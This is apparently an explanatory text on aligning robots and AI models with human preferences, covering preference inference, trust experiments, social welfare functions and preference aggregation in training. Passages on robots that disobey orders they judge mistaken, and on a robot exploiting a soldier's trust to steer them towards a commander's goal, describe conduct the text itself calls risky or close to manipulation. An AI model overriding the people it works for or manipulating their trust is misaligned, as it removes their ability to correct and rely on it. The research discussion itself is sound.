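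Suppose a designer tests the armoured robot in an evacuated town and writes a reward that covers only health and time. The robot then works in a town with residents. The reward gives no weight to hurting a resident, but any weight would have produced the same behaviour in the empty town, so the robot should treat this weight as unknown. Say it considers three equally likely values, under which hurting a resident is as bad as losing 0, 10 or 100 seconds. A route through the market saves 15 seconds but has a 20% chance of hurting a resident, so the expected loss is 0, 2 or 20 seconds.

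The average of these losses is about 7 seconds, so a robot that plans with the average reward goes through the market. A robot that plans for the worst of the three values avoids it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because planning with the average ignores how uncertain the robot is. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, planning with the average gives better results in the long run. Worst-case planning makes more sense when the probabilities are rough guesses, as they would be here.

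"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated maps. The designer's training map had only dirt and grass around the target, while 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even without a lava detector. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as the target. No human designers took part. The model also assumes that designers' errors are random, but the habits Booth and colleagues found among practitioners suggest that they aren't.

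The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises. A robot that stays out of lava because it has never seen any will also stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. In the town, the robot would ask how much a resident's safety is worth before choosing a route.

### Learning from one choice

The robot in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* learns w from what the soldier does after hearing its advice. It uses a simple model of the soldier. With a probability equal to their trust in the robot, t, the soldier does what the robot recommends. Otherwise the soldier decides alone, and the chance of using the armour is

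q = 1/(1 + e^(−κd))

where d is the expected loss without armour minus the loss with it. The rationality coefficient κ says how reliably the soldier picks the better option. At zero the soldier chooses at random, and as κ rises the soldier makes fewer mistakes.

In this example, the chance of a gunman at a site is 0.7, t is 0.4 and κ is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the robot considers only two values of w, 0.5 and 0.8, and initially treats them as equally likely.

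| | If w is 0.5 | If w is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without armour | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Loss with armour | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Chance of armour when deciding alone | 18% | 97% |
| Chance of armour against the robot's advice | 11% | 58% |
| Chance of armour on the robot's advice | 51% | 98% |

If the robot advises against armour and the soldier uses it anyway, the robot's belief in 0.8 rises from 0.50 to 0.58/(0.58 + 0.11), or about 0.84. If the robot recommends armour and the soldier uses it, the belief rises only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.51), or about 0.66. The second rise is smaller because a soldier who follows the advice may just be trusting the robot, while under this model a soldier who rejects it must have decided alone.

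The more the soldier trusts the robot, the less the robot learns when the soldier follows its advice. With trust at 0.9, if the soldier uses the armour on the robot's advice, the robot's belief in 0.8 rises only to 0.52. If the soldier rejects advice, that belief rises to 0.84 whatever the level of trust, but a trusting soldier seldom does so.

The difference affects what an adopting robot does next. The robot plans with its average estimate of w, which starts at 0.65. If it considers only the current site, it initially recommends armour when the chance of a gunman is above 54%. That threshold drops to 33% after the soldier uses armour against the robot's advice, and to 43% after the soldier uses it following the robot's advice.

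### What choices cannot reveal

The update assumes κ is known. At a site with a 70% threat level, a soldier with a w of 0.8 and a κ of 1 uses the armour as often as a more consistent soldier with a w of 0.69 and a κ of 2. The robot can tell them apart by watching them at sites with other threat levels.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to detect. A soldier with a w of 0.5 and a κ of 1 might think the armour takes 5 units of time when it really takes 10. At every threat level, this soldier makes each choice with the same probability as a soldier who knows the true delay and has a w of two thirds and a κ of 0.75, so the robot cannot tell them apart from their choices, however many missions it observes.

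The two soldiers need different help. The well-informed one wants armour at sites above 50%. The mistaken one also uses it there, but by their own values it is never worth 10 units of time. If the robot adopts a w of two thirds for both, it will keep recommending armour to the mistaken soldier, who would stop using it if they knew how long it takes. At a 70% site, each recommendation leaves that soldier 1.5 units worse off. The robot can fix this by telling the soldier the true delay, or by asking how long they think the armour takes.

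In the experiment described below, the screen showed participants the drone's estimate of the threat and the average search times with and without armour. This probably prevented many mistakes of this kind. A designer whose users lack this information should be more cautious about inferring preferences from their choices.

### Letting the person see what the machine has learned

A soldier who can see a robot's estimate of their preferences can correct it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 135 people in a game where a human commander guides three robot scouts across an unknown map. The commander received weights for four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts had to work out these weights from the proposals the commander accepted or rejected.

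The scouts' learning method assumed that the commander was trying to teach them. It took into account both how well each response fitted a given set of weights and why the commander had chosen that response over the alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues split participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the scouts' proposals, another also got a sentence on the main benefit of each, and the third got a fuller explanation of benefits and drawbacks, including how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. They measured alignment by comparing rankings of the four goals, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

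By the end, agreement between the scouts' ranking and the commander's was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement came from the feedback people gave once they knew the reasons for a scout's proposals. People who got no explanations never became better at guessing the scouts' goals. People who got full explanations guessed best, but their better understanding did not clearly improve what the scouts learned.

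At a score of 0.5, many goals are still in the wrong order. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. The study shows that explanations improve mutual understanding, but Yuan and colleagues left the effect on the team's task performance to later work.

Designers also have to choose the form of an explanation. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish explanations that show the attributes and weights from those that show how the machine would act. They expected weights to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones, and proposed an experiment to test this. The robot in the town search could display a w of 0.62 or say that it will recommend armour when the chance of a gunman is above 61%. The two statements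 are equivalent, but a soldier would probably find the second easier to correct.

### Obeying orders or inferred preferences

So far the soldier has made the final choice at each site. If the soldier gives orders to the armoured robot instead, the designer has to decide whether the robot should ever disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on those preferences.

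They proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. For example, a soldier with a w of 0.8 might order the robot into nine sites with a 90% chance of a gunman, then hold it back at a tenth such site because he is tired. Going in without armour there has an expected loss of 7.2, compared with 2 for sending the robot. The inferring robot treats the tenth order as a mistake and goes in.

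People who make more errors eventually gain more from a robot that infers their preferences from their orders, but the gain takes longer to appear because their orders are weaker evidence of what they prefer. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

However, the soldier may have held the robot back because a child was standing in the doorway. If the robot's model has no attribute for bystanders, the order looks like a mistake to the robot. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing attributes disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. More experience doesn't fix this. Hadfield-Menell writes that a robot with an incomplete model will always have some chance of choosing a worse action.

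Unnecessary attributes did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the full benefit. A designer who is unsure whether an attribute matters should therefore include it.

Milli and colleagues also had the robot test its own model. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led to the same action. If the check often fails, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. An order to use the armour at a site with no chance of a gunman would fail the check, because no w below 1 can justify the delay. The test helped robots whose models were missing attributes and did not hurt the others in the long run.

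These results came from proofs and simulations in which people's errors followed a simple random pattern. *When Robots Say No* (2025) has since introduced a benchmark for ethical disobedience by robots. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should lean towards obedience for now, which seems right until designers have better evidence about real people's mistakes.

### What happened when a robot adopted people's weights

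Even if the robot estimates w correctly, adopting it may not help the team. In 2024, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* examined whether it does, first with simulated people and then with real people.

In the simulated search, trust rose when the robot's advice turned out at least as well for the person as the alternative would have, and fell when it turned out worse. The researchers varied the weights of both the person and the robot, and set the chance of a gunman at either 0.3 or 0.7. Pairing a cautious person with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse, could leave trust very low by the end of the mission, and this effect was much stronger at 0.7. When the threat was low, people often kept trusting a robot whose weights differed from theirs, because its risky advice seldom led to an injury.

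They then compared a robot that adopted the person's weight with one that kept a w of 0.5. At a w of 0.5, using the armour is never the better choice, because waiting for it always loses at least as much as going in without it. People with a w below 0.5 agreed, so they trusted the two robots similarly. People with a higher w lost trust in the fixed robot, particularly at the higher threat level, but kept trusting the one that adapted.

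In the experiment with real people, 24 students each completed three missions of 40 sites, 23 of which had gunmen. They had 25 minutes for each mission and rated their trust after every site. Each mission used a different robot, and the researchers varied the order. One robot assumed that the person shared its weights. Another learned the person's weights but used them only to predict the person's behaviour and judge its own success. The third learned the weights and used them to plan.

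| Average result | No learning | Learns, keeps own weights | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

People trusted the robot that adopted their preferences clearly more and found working with it less demanding. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reported the same pattern of trust in an earlier version of the study with 12 people.

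The differences in performance were not statistically significant, even though the researchers scored each mission by the weights the participant had stated beforehand. The University of Michigan nevertheless announced in a press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, that team performance improved. The experiment didn't demonstrate an improvement, though with only 24 people and widely varying scores, it could have missed a real gain of a few points.

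The researchers suggest that participants had enough information to decide for themselves, and made much the same choices whichever robot advised them. The adopting robot then matched more of those choices, which would raise trust without changing the outcome. In the model of Amin and colleagues, people similarly trust a machine that agrees with them. The lower workload is a real benefit, but the higher trust isn't evidence that the robot gave better advice.

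The result also depends on what the adopting robot is compared with. Bhat and Shi describe another experiment, with 30 people, in which the robots started with typical weights estimated from earlier participants. Average trust was 0.73 for the robot that didn't learn, 0.71 for the one that learned but kept its own weights, and 0.72 for the one that adopted the person's. Performance averaged 61.5, 60.3 and 55.8, again without a significant difference. People were less willing to rely on the adopting robot in future than on the one that didn't learn, perhaps because its changing advice was harder to predict.

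For a team like this one, a good average may therefore give much of the benefit of learning each person's preferences. All the participants were students at one university, and most people in this task care more about health than time, so a single estimate suited them fairly well. It would probably suit a more varied group less well. If the designer has data on similar users, it makes sense to start from their average and have the robot adjust only when someone's choices clearly differ from it.

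### When adopting a teammate's weights is the wrong choice

A very cautious soldier may lose trust in a robot that shares their caution. With a w of 0.95, armour is the right choice even at a site with a 10% chance of a gunman, because using it loses 0.5, while going in without it loses 0.95 on average. But nine times out of ten there is no gunman, and the soldier sees only wasted time. In the simulation, trust stayed low when the person and the robot were both extremely risk-averse. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* suggests a compromise between the robot's weights and the person's in such cases, but nobody had tested this idea yet.

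The simulation assumes that people judge advice by what happened at the last site. If real soldiers do the same, the designer could first try showing them how a policy performs over many sites. Changing the weights to suit someone's reaction to luck would give them advice that is worse by their own values.

The robot may also be using the weight of a commander who has other towns to search. Suppose the commander's w is 0.5 and the soldier's is 0.8. At a 70% site, a robot using the commander's weight would advise going in without armour. In the model used for the Bayesian update, a soldier whose trust is 0.4 follows that advice about 42% of the time, rising to about 66% if trust is 0.65. The robot serves the commander better when the soldier trusts it, but it loses trust by giving advice the soldier dislikes.

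A robot that plans ahead can give way to the soldier where doing so least affects the commander's objective. By the commander's weight, using the armour loses only 0.5 more than going without it at a 90% site, but 3.5 more at a 30% site. The robot could recommend armour at the 90% site to keep the soldier's trust, and rely on that trust when it recommends going without armour at the 30% site.

This is reasonable if the soldier knows whose priorities the robot is following. Otherwise it comes close to manipulation, since the robot is using its knowledge of the soldier to steer them towards someone else's goal. Bhat and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which people who distrusted a robot did the opposite of what it advised, and the robot could manipulate their trust unless its reward included a term for gaining trust. In their own model, a distrustful person relies on their own judgement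 instead. This removes the problem only if the robot and the person have the same values.

Some limits apply whatever the person prefers. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, proposed a framework for household robots that combines people's preferences with physical constraints. The armoured robot would need something similar because its battery is limited, even if a soldier wants armour at every site.

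The robot's update also assumes that w is fixed. If a soldier with three minutes left accepts risks that they refused at the start, the robot treats the new choices as noise or as evidence about w for the whole mission. The Michigan researchers planned to drop this assumption next. A designer could let w depend on the time remaining, or have the robot ask the soldier about sudden changes in their choices.

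### Aligning with a decision-maker the user trusts

A machine can adopt the weights of someone other than its user. In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced In the Moment, a programme to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in situations with no agreed right answer against which to score an algorithm. The programme also tests whether a closer match makes other people more willing to delegate to it.

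The first phase covered military medical triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first with limited supplies. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, which describes its own work for the programme, Kitware reports that its systems matched human decision-makers on several attributes better than baseline models did and earned higher trust ratings. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* lists two further results, that alignment predicts trust and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation.

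These findings agree with the results on trust from the town-search experiment and go further on delegation. They don't establish that the aligned systems made better triage decisions, because that would require an agreed standard for judging those decisions, which the programme set out to do without. A system can also match a medic's priorities closely without matching those of the patients, who are stakeholders in triage too.

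The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. Decisions there have to balance keeping data confidential, intact and available, as Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains. This phase also aims to let people delegate decisions without supervising each one. Participants in the town search could ignore a robot that had misjudged their weights, and often did. A person who has delegated the whole decision can't correct the error that way, so the machine's estimate of their weights needs to be accurate beforehand.

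## Combining the utilities of stakeholders who disagree

The commander and the soldier weigh health against time differently, so they can want opposite advice at the same site. The people whose houses the team searches may care about neither the soldier's health nor the commander's schedule, and nobody has asked them what they value. A designer who wants a single team objective has to decide whose utilities to include and how to combine them.

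### Whose utilities go in

The soldier works beside the robot and wants to get home unhurt. The commander manages the mission and wants it finished. The army owns the robot and would rather not repair it. The residents are outside the team and want their homes and families unharmed.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a machine is aligned only relative to some principal. A robot can serve the commander well and the residents badly, so a designer should ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. LaCroix calls the people who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system its shareholders, and the people it affects its stakeholders. The worst failures occur where these two groups do not overlap.

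Predictive policing is LaCroix's main example. The programs are meant to forecast crime from arrest records, which mostly show where the police have been. The programs send officers back to neighbourhoods that were already heavily patrolled, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. The residents bear the consequences and have the least access to anyone who could correct the program.

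The term "stakeholders" is broad enough to cover both a soldier ordered to use a robot and the company that sold it. It is probably more useful to ask who can change the machine's utility function and who can refuse its advice. In the town search, the commander can change the function, the soldier can refuse the advice, and the residents can do neither.

Designers are unlikely to avoid the choice by finding values that everybody shares. As LaCroix points out, a group has fewer preferences in common as it grows, until only abstractions such as fairness are left, and these are too vague to guide a machine. LaCroix expects the problem to get worse as systems become more general and more widely used. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow goal and few principals.

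One group of researchers has tried to measure this kind of disagreement. A 2025 article in Stuff by one of them, a doctoral student at the University of Connecticut, gives the example of a self-driving car about to have an accident. A pedestrian might want it to brake hard, while its passenger might prefer it to swerve. The researchers' score for misalignment depends on who is involved, what each wants and how much each issue matters to them. In simulations, the score was highest when goals were evenly spread and fell when most agents shared one. But a minority can be in just as much danger when the score is low, for example if 95 people want the car to swerve and the other five are standing where it would go.

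### Sum, minimum and product

A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number for the group. It can add the utilities, multiply them, or take the minimum, which counts only the worst-off person. Multiplying gives the same gain more weight when it goes to someone whose utility is low.

Suppose the team has three plans for a street. In plan A, the armoured robot breaks down every door without warning. In plan C, the team moves the residents out first, which takes most of the day. Plan B is a compromise.

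| Plan | Soldier | Commander | Resident | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 4 | 224 |

The sum picks A, the minimum picks B and the product picks C, even though all three start from the same figures.

Suppose the resident had used a scale three times as long, giving the plans 3, 18 and 21. The resident's wishes are the same, but the sums become 22, 30 and 33, so the sum now picks C. Every product triples, so the product still picks C. The minimum still picks B, but its choice can also depend on the scale. If the resident's original figures were a third as large, the minimum would pick C.

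The product has a different weakness. Adding 10 to all the resident's original figures changes the product's choice to A but doesn't affect the sum's. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero, and it makes sense only when everyone's utility is above that zero. In the bargaining theory that John Nash founded in 1950, zero is what each person would get if the talks failed. This works well between parties who can both walk away. But if the army would carry out plan A when talks fail, neither the soldier nor the commander gains from B or C, and the resident is left with plan A.

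Adding utilities requires measuring everyone's in the same unit, multiplying them requires a zero point for each person, and taking the minimum requires both a common unit and a common zero point. A designer can't choose between these rules on fairness alone, because each requires different information about the people.

### Why utilities are hard to compare between people

Measuring each person's utility carefully doesn't supply a common unit for comparing people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain the standard method. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to a banana and 0 to a coconut. A strawberry gets 0.7 if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut. A second person may give the same answer, but their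 answers don't show which of them enjoys fruit more. The analyst could also have used any other two fruits as the end points, which would change the scale's zero and unit but not the person's choices.

An obvious fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their best plan scores 1 and their worst scores 0, but then adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the winner. For the three plans in the table, the rescaled totals are 2.00 for A, 1.23 for B and 1.50 for C, so A wins. Suppose someone adds a plan D, worth 0 to the soldier, 0 to the commander and 1 to the resident. Nobody prefers D to A. But D becomes the worst plan for the soldier and the commander, so rescaling shrinks the differences between their scores for the other plans. The totals become 2.00 for A, 2.10 for B and 2.24 for C, and C wins.

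Rescaling each stakeholder's utilities to run from 0 to 1 treats everyone's worst outcome as equally bad. If a resident could lose a home and a commander could lose twenty minutes, both losses count as a drop from 1 to 0.

Health economists use a version of another method, the person trade-off. A panel might judge that sparing 20 residents a night out of their homes is as good as sparing one soldier a wound. Each resident's night away from home then counts for a twentieth of a wound. This gives a designer a usable number, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the method assumes value adds up across people, so it can't be used to argue that it does. They also describe a method that treats the smallest change in pleasure a person can notice as the same size for everyone. Someone who notices finer differences would then count as gaining more from the same improvement.

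Some comparisons between stakeholders are easy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear it. Almost anyone would say that preventing the illness matters more, but utility theory doesn't supply the reason. That has to come from a moral judgement. In the town search, the designer could ask soldiers, commanders and residents to settle a few such comparisons and write down the answers where they can all see them.

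### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that a few plausible premises force a group's utility to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, the theorem needs the following:

- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, so that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
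- The group's evaluation follows the same theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version further assumes that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another.

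Two coin tosses show where the adding comes from. Suppose a soldier and a resident can each end the day safe or hurt. The first toss leaves both safe on heads and both hurt on tails. The second leaves only the soldier safe on heads and only the resident safe on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of safety in both tosses, so by the last premise the tosses are equally good for the group. If U is the group's utility, and both people being hurt counts as 0, then

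½ U(both safe) = ½ U(only the soldier safe) + ½ U(only the resident safe)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of both people being safe is the sum of the two separate values. Similar steps cover outcomes between safe and hurt. When a choice affects only the soldier, the group has to rank the options as the soldier does, so the soldier's part of the sum must be their own utility times a fixed weight.

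The theorem doesn't provide the weights, and they can easily decide the result. In the original table, if the soldier and the commander each have a weight of 1, the plan with the highest weighted sum changes from A to C when the resident's weight rises above about 1.17.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also derive equal weights, but from impartiality, the principle that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Both arguments require well-being to be comparable between people. Where it isn't, Harsanyi held that a group that accepts his premises must still act as if it had made the comparison, much as a rational gambler acts as if they had assigned probabilities. Even if he was right, this doesn't help a designer choose the numbers.

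Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure amounts of well-being. Suppose the figures in the table are amounts of well-being, and each person's utility is the square root of their figure. The sums of utilities are then 7.16 for A, 7.35 for B and 7.47 for C, so the group should choose C, although A has the most total well-being. Square roots make each extra unit of well-being count for less, which favours people who have little and also makes a person cautious about gambling with their own well-being. Under the theorem, therefore, if it is right to be cautious on each person's behalf, it is also right to give priority to the worse off.

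Other critics reject a premise. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first coin toss to the second, because the second is certain to leave one person safe and the other hurt. This preference violates the last premise, since neither person has a better chance of safety in the first toss. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to the group. Suppose a shelter has one place left and two residents have equal claims to it. If giving it to either is equally good, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than simply giving it to the first resident, but many people would say the coin is fairer.

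These objections matter little when stakes are small and choices are frequent, as with minutes of delay spread over many searches. They matter much more for plans like A, which leaves one person with almost nothing.

### When principals expect different things

Soldiers, commanders and residents often disagree about what is likely to happen as well as about what they want. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out how differing beliefs affect a weighted sum of utilities. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

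If the robot splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour. But a robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't give both an expected 27, whatever the weights.

Critch and Russell proved a general version of this result. They call a policy Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if any policy that is better for one principal is worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. An efficient machine has to use each principal's beliefs when it estimates how well an action serves that principal. It also has to change the weights as events unfold:

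new weight ∝ old weight × probability the principal gave to what happened

Suppose the commander and the soldier start with equal weights. The commander thinks the chance that the north road is blocked is 90%, and the soldier thinks it is 30%. The road turns out to be blocked. The weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 for the commander and 0.25 for the soldier. If the road had been open, the soldier's weight would have been 0.875. After three events like the blocked road, the commander's weight is about 0.96, and the soldier's wishes hardly affect what the machine does.

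Critch (2017) concedes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that this is "a little counterintuitive" but argues that the principals have to agree to it if they want an efficient machine. Otherwise, they pass up a bet that each of them would like to make.

People accept arrangements like this when money is at stake. For example, two companies that disagree about next year's sales may sign a contract that favours one if sales rise and the other if they fall. People might also accept such an arrangement for hours of a shared machine's time, but there are good reasons to expect resistance when the stakes are higher.

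The gain exists only in the principals' own estimates. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but they can't both be right, because there is only one cake, worth 30 to whoever gets it. An outsider who thinks the two colours equally likely would expect each of them to get 15, which is less than the 20 from sharing. The loser may also refuse to honour the bet once they see the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem, saying that such contracts could help negotiations if the principals stay willing to uphold them afterwards.

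The rule is even harder to defend when the weights apply to people's safety. A resident who didn't expect gunmen on their street would count for less in the plan to evacuate residents. LaCroix observes that developers, companies and regulators know things about a system that the people it affects don't. If better information leads to better forecasts, an efficient machine would tend to shift weight towards the people who already control it.

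The theorem avoids this by assuming that the principals know one another's beliefs and have already taken them into account. Critch lists two cases as open problems, one where a principal knows more than the other and one where principals misreport their beliefs. Efficiency is also a weak requirement, since a machine that serves only one principal is efficient too.

A designer could instead use people's forecasting records to choose whose forecasts the robot uses, and keep the weights on their interests fixed. The principals could then no longer make the bets they wanted to make. But a soldier who was wrong about the north road would probably find it easier to accept a robot that discounts their next forecast than one that discounts their injuries.

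### When only rankings are known

Designers often have only stakeholders' rankings, not their utilities. In the original table, the soldier and the commander rank plan A first and the resident ranks it last, so A beats each of the other plans by two votes to one. A also wins under the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, with 4 points to C's 3 and B's 2. The rankings show that the resident likes A least, but not that the resident would lose nearly everything under it.

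Rankings can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the commander prefers A to B to C, the soldier prefers C to A to B, and the resident prefers B to C to A. Then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule can't solve the problem. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

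- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting on pairs fails because the first option can beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but it breaks the second condition, since adding or moving a third option can change which of two others ranks higher. Plan D caused a similar problem when everyone's scale ran from 0 to 1.

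Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite work from 1977 that traces Arrow's result to its assumption that utilities are only rankings and can't be compared between people. The result shows how little a group can do without comparing its members' gains and losses at all. Once some comparison is possible, the group can sum or average its members' utilities, though Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open.

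### Training language models on people who disagree

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale, because much of their data consists of people's choices between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits one reward function to all these choices and then trains the model to score well on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argued that developers should draw on the theory of voting when combining people's choices.

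*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted function as that of a "mythical user", a single person whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices. When nothing limits how far training can change the model, this method amounts to a Borda count, in which each answer's score depends on the share of comparisons it wins.

To measure what this loses, Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's choices follow the same curve as those of the soldier deciding alone, with β in place of κ and the difference in utility between the two answers in place of d. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Suppose β is 5. For 70% of users, answer X is worth 0.2 and answer Y is worth 0. For the other 30%, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. X wins about 51% of the comparisons, so training favours it, even though X gives users an average utility of 0.14 and Y would give them 0.30.

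The method underweights strong preferences because the curve relating preference strength to choice probability flattens as preferences get stronger. Users in the majority choose X 73% of the time, 23 points above chance. Users in the minority choose Y 99% of the time, 49 points above chance. The minority's preference is five times as strong but counts only about twice as much.

Gölz and colleagues divide the best possible average utility by the average that a method achieves, which is about 2.1 in this example. They call the worst such ratio over all possible groups of users the method's distortion. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

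(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This limit is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10. It gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Someone who sometimes picks the answer they like less is revealing that they don't mind much either way. If everyone always picked their favourite, the comparisons would be pure rankings again.

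When β is large, the usual training method has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice this lower limit. Developers normally also keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or have no upper limit if the pairs of answers are sampled unfavourably. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. It achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings.

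These are worst cases, so they don't show that users of ordinary chatbots lose half the satisfaction they could have had. Nash learning doesn't always help, either. When X and Y are the only possible answers, it also picks X.

A system that knows something about its users can do better by giving different groups different answers. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could give X to the majority and Y to the minority, raising the average to 0.44. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for tailoring answers to groups that may overlap, such as students and parents. The method learns from one comparison per user and, given enough data, matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once.

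A test of the new method used real people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Averaged over repeated runs, the best single choice or mixture of coffees for the worst-served group would have been 8% better for that group than the new method's result and 28% better than Nash learning's. The gain over Nash learning is clear, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering an open question.

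Somebody still has to choose the groups in advance, and the method needs more data when the smallest group is a small share of users. A machine also can't give people different answers when they share one outcome. Unlike a chatbot that can recommend a different coffee to each person, the team can search the street in only one way.

Echenique and colleagues instead infer strength of preference from how quickly people choose. In their model, a person gathers evidence for both options until one is far enough ahead, so a large difference in utility tends to produce a quick decision. They proved that a suitable weighted average of response times recovers the average difference in utility, even if every person is anonymous and makes only one choice. On simulated data and an existing dataset about choices over time, their estimates kept improving with more data, while estimates from choices alone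 stopped improving at a fixed error. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, but recording them would cost very little.

The method assumes that everyone needs the same lead in the evidence before deciding. A soldier trained to make quick decisions would therefore appear to have strong preferences, and a careful resident weak ones. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this. But the assumption is itself a comparison between people, so the method does not avoid the difficulty of comparing them, though this comparison may be easier to check.

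### Agreeing on norms instead of adding preferences

*The Sign Estimator* (2025), another method for learning from users who differ, also targets average utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether average utility is the right target, even if a developer could measure it accurately.

Averaging people's answers can mislead, partly because the answers depend on the question. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. The same users might say no if asked whether the model should do it, all things considered. Averages can also hide harm. If most raters of a model's answers don't notice a slur against a minority, the average rating won't reflect it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most, or giving all the weight to the strongest objection. In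 the copyright case, it suggests giving the copyright holders a veto.

It proposes instead that a machine follow norms that suit its role and that stakeholders have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should avoid harmful language whoever the user is. It argues that developers already train assistants more like this than their own descriptions suggest, because they usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and seldom ask which answer the raters would personally like to receive.

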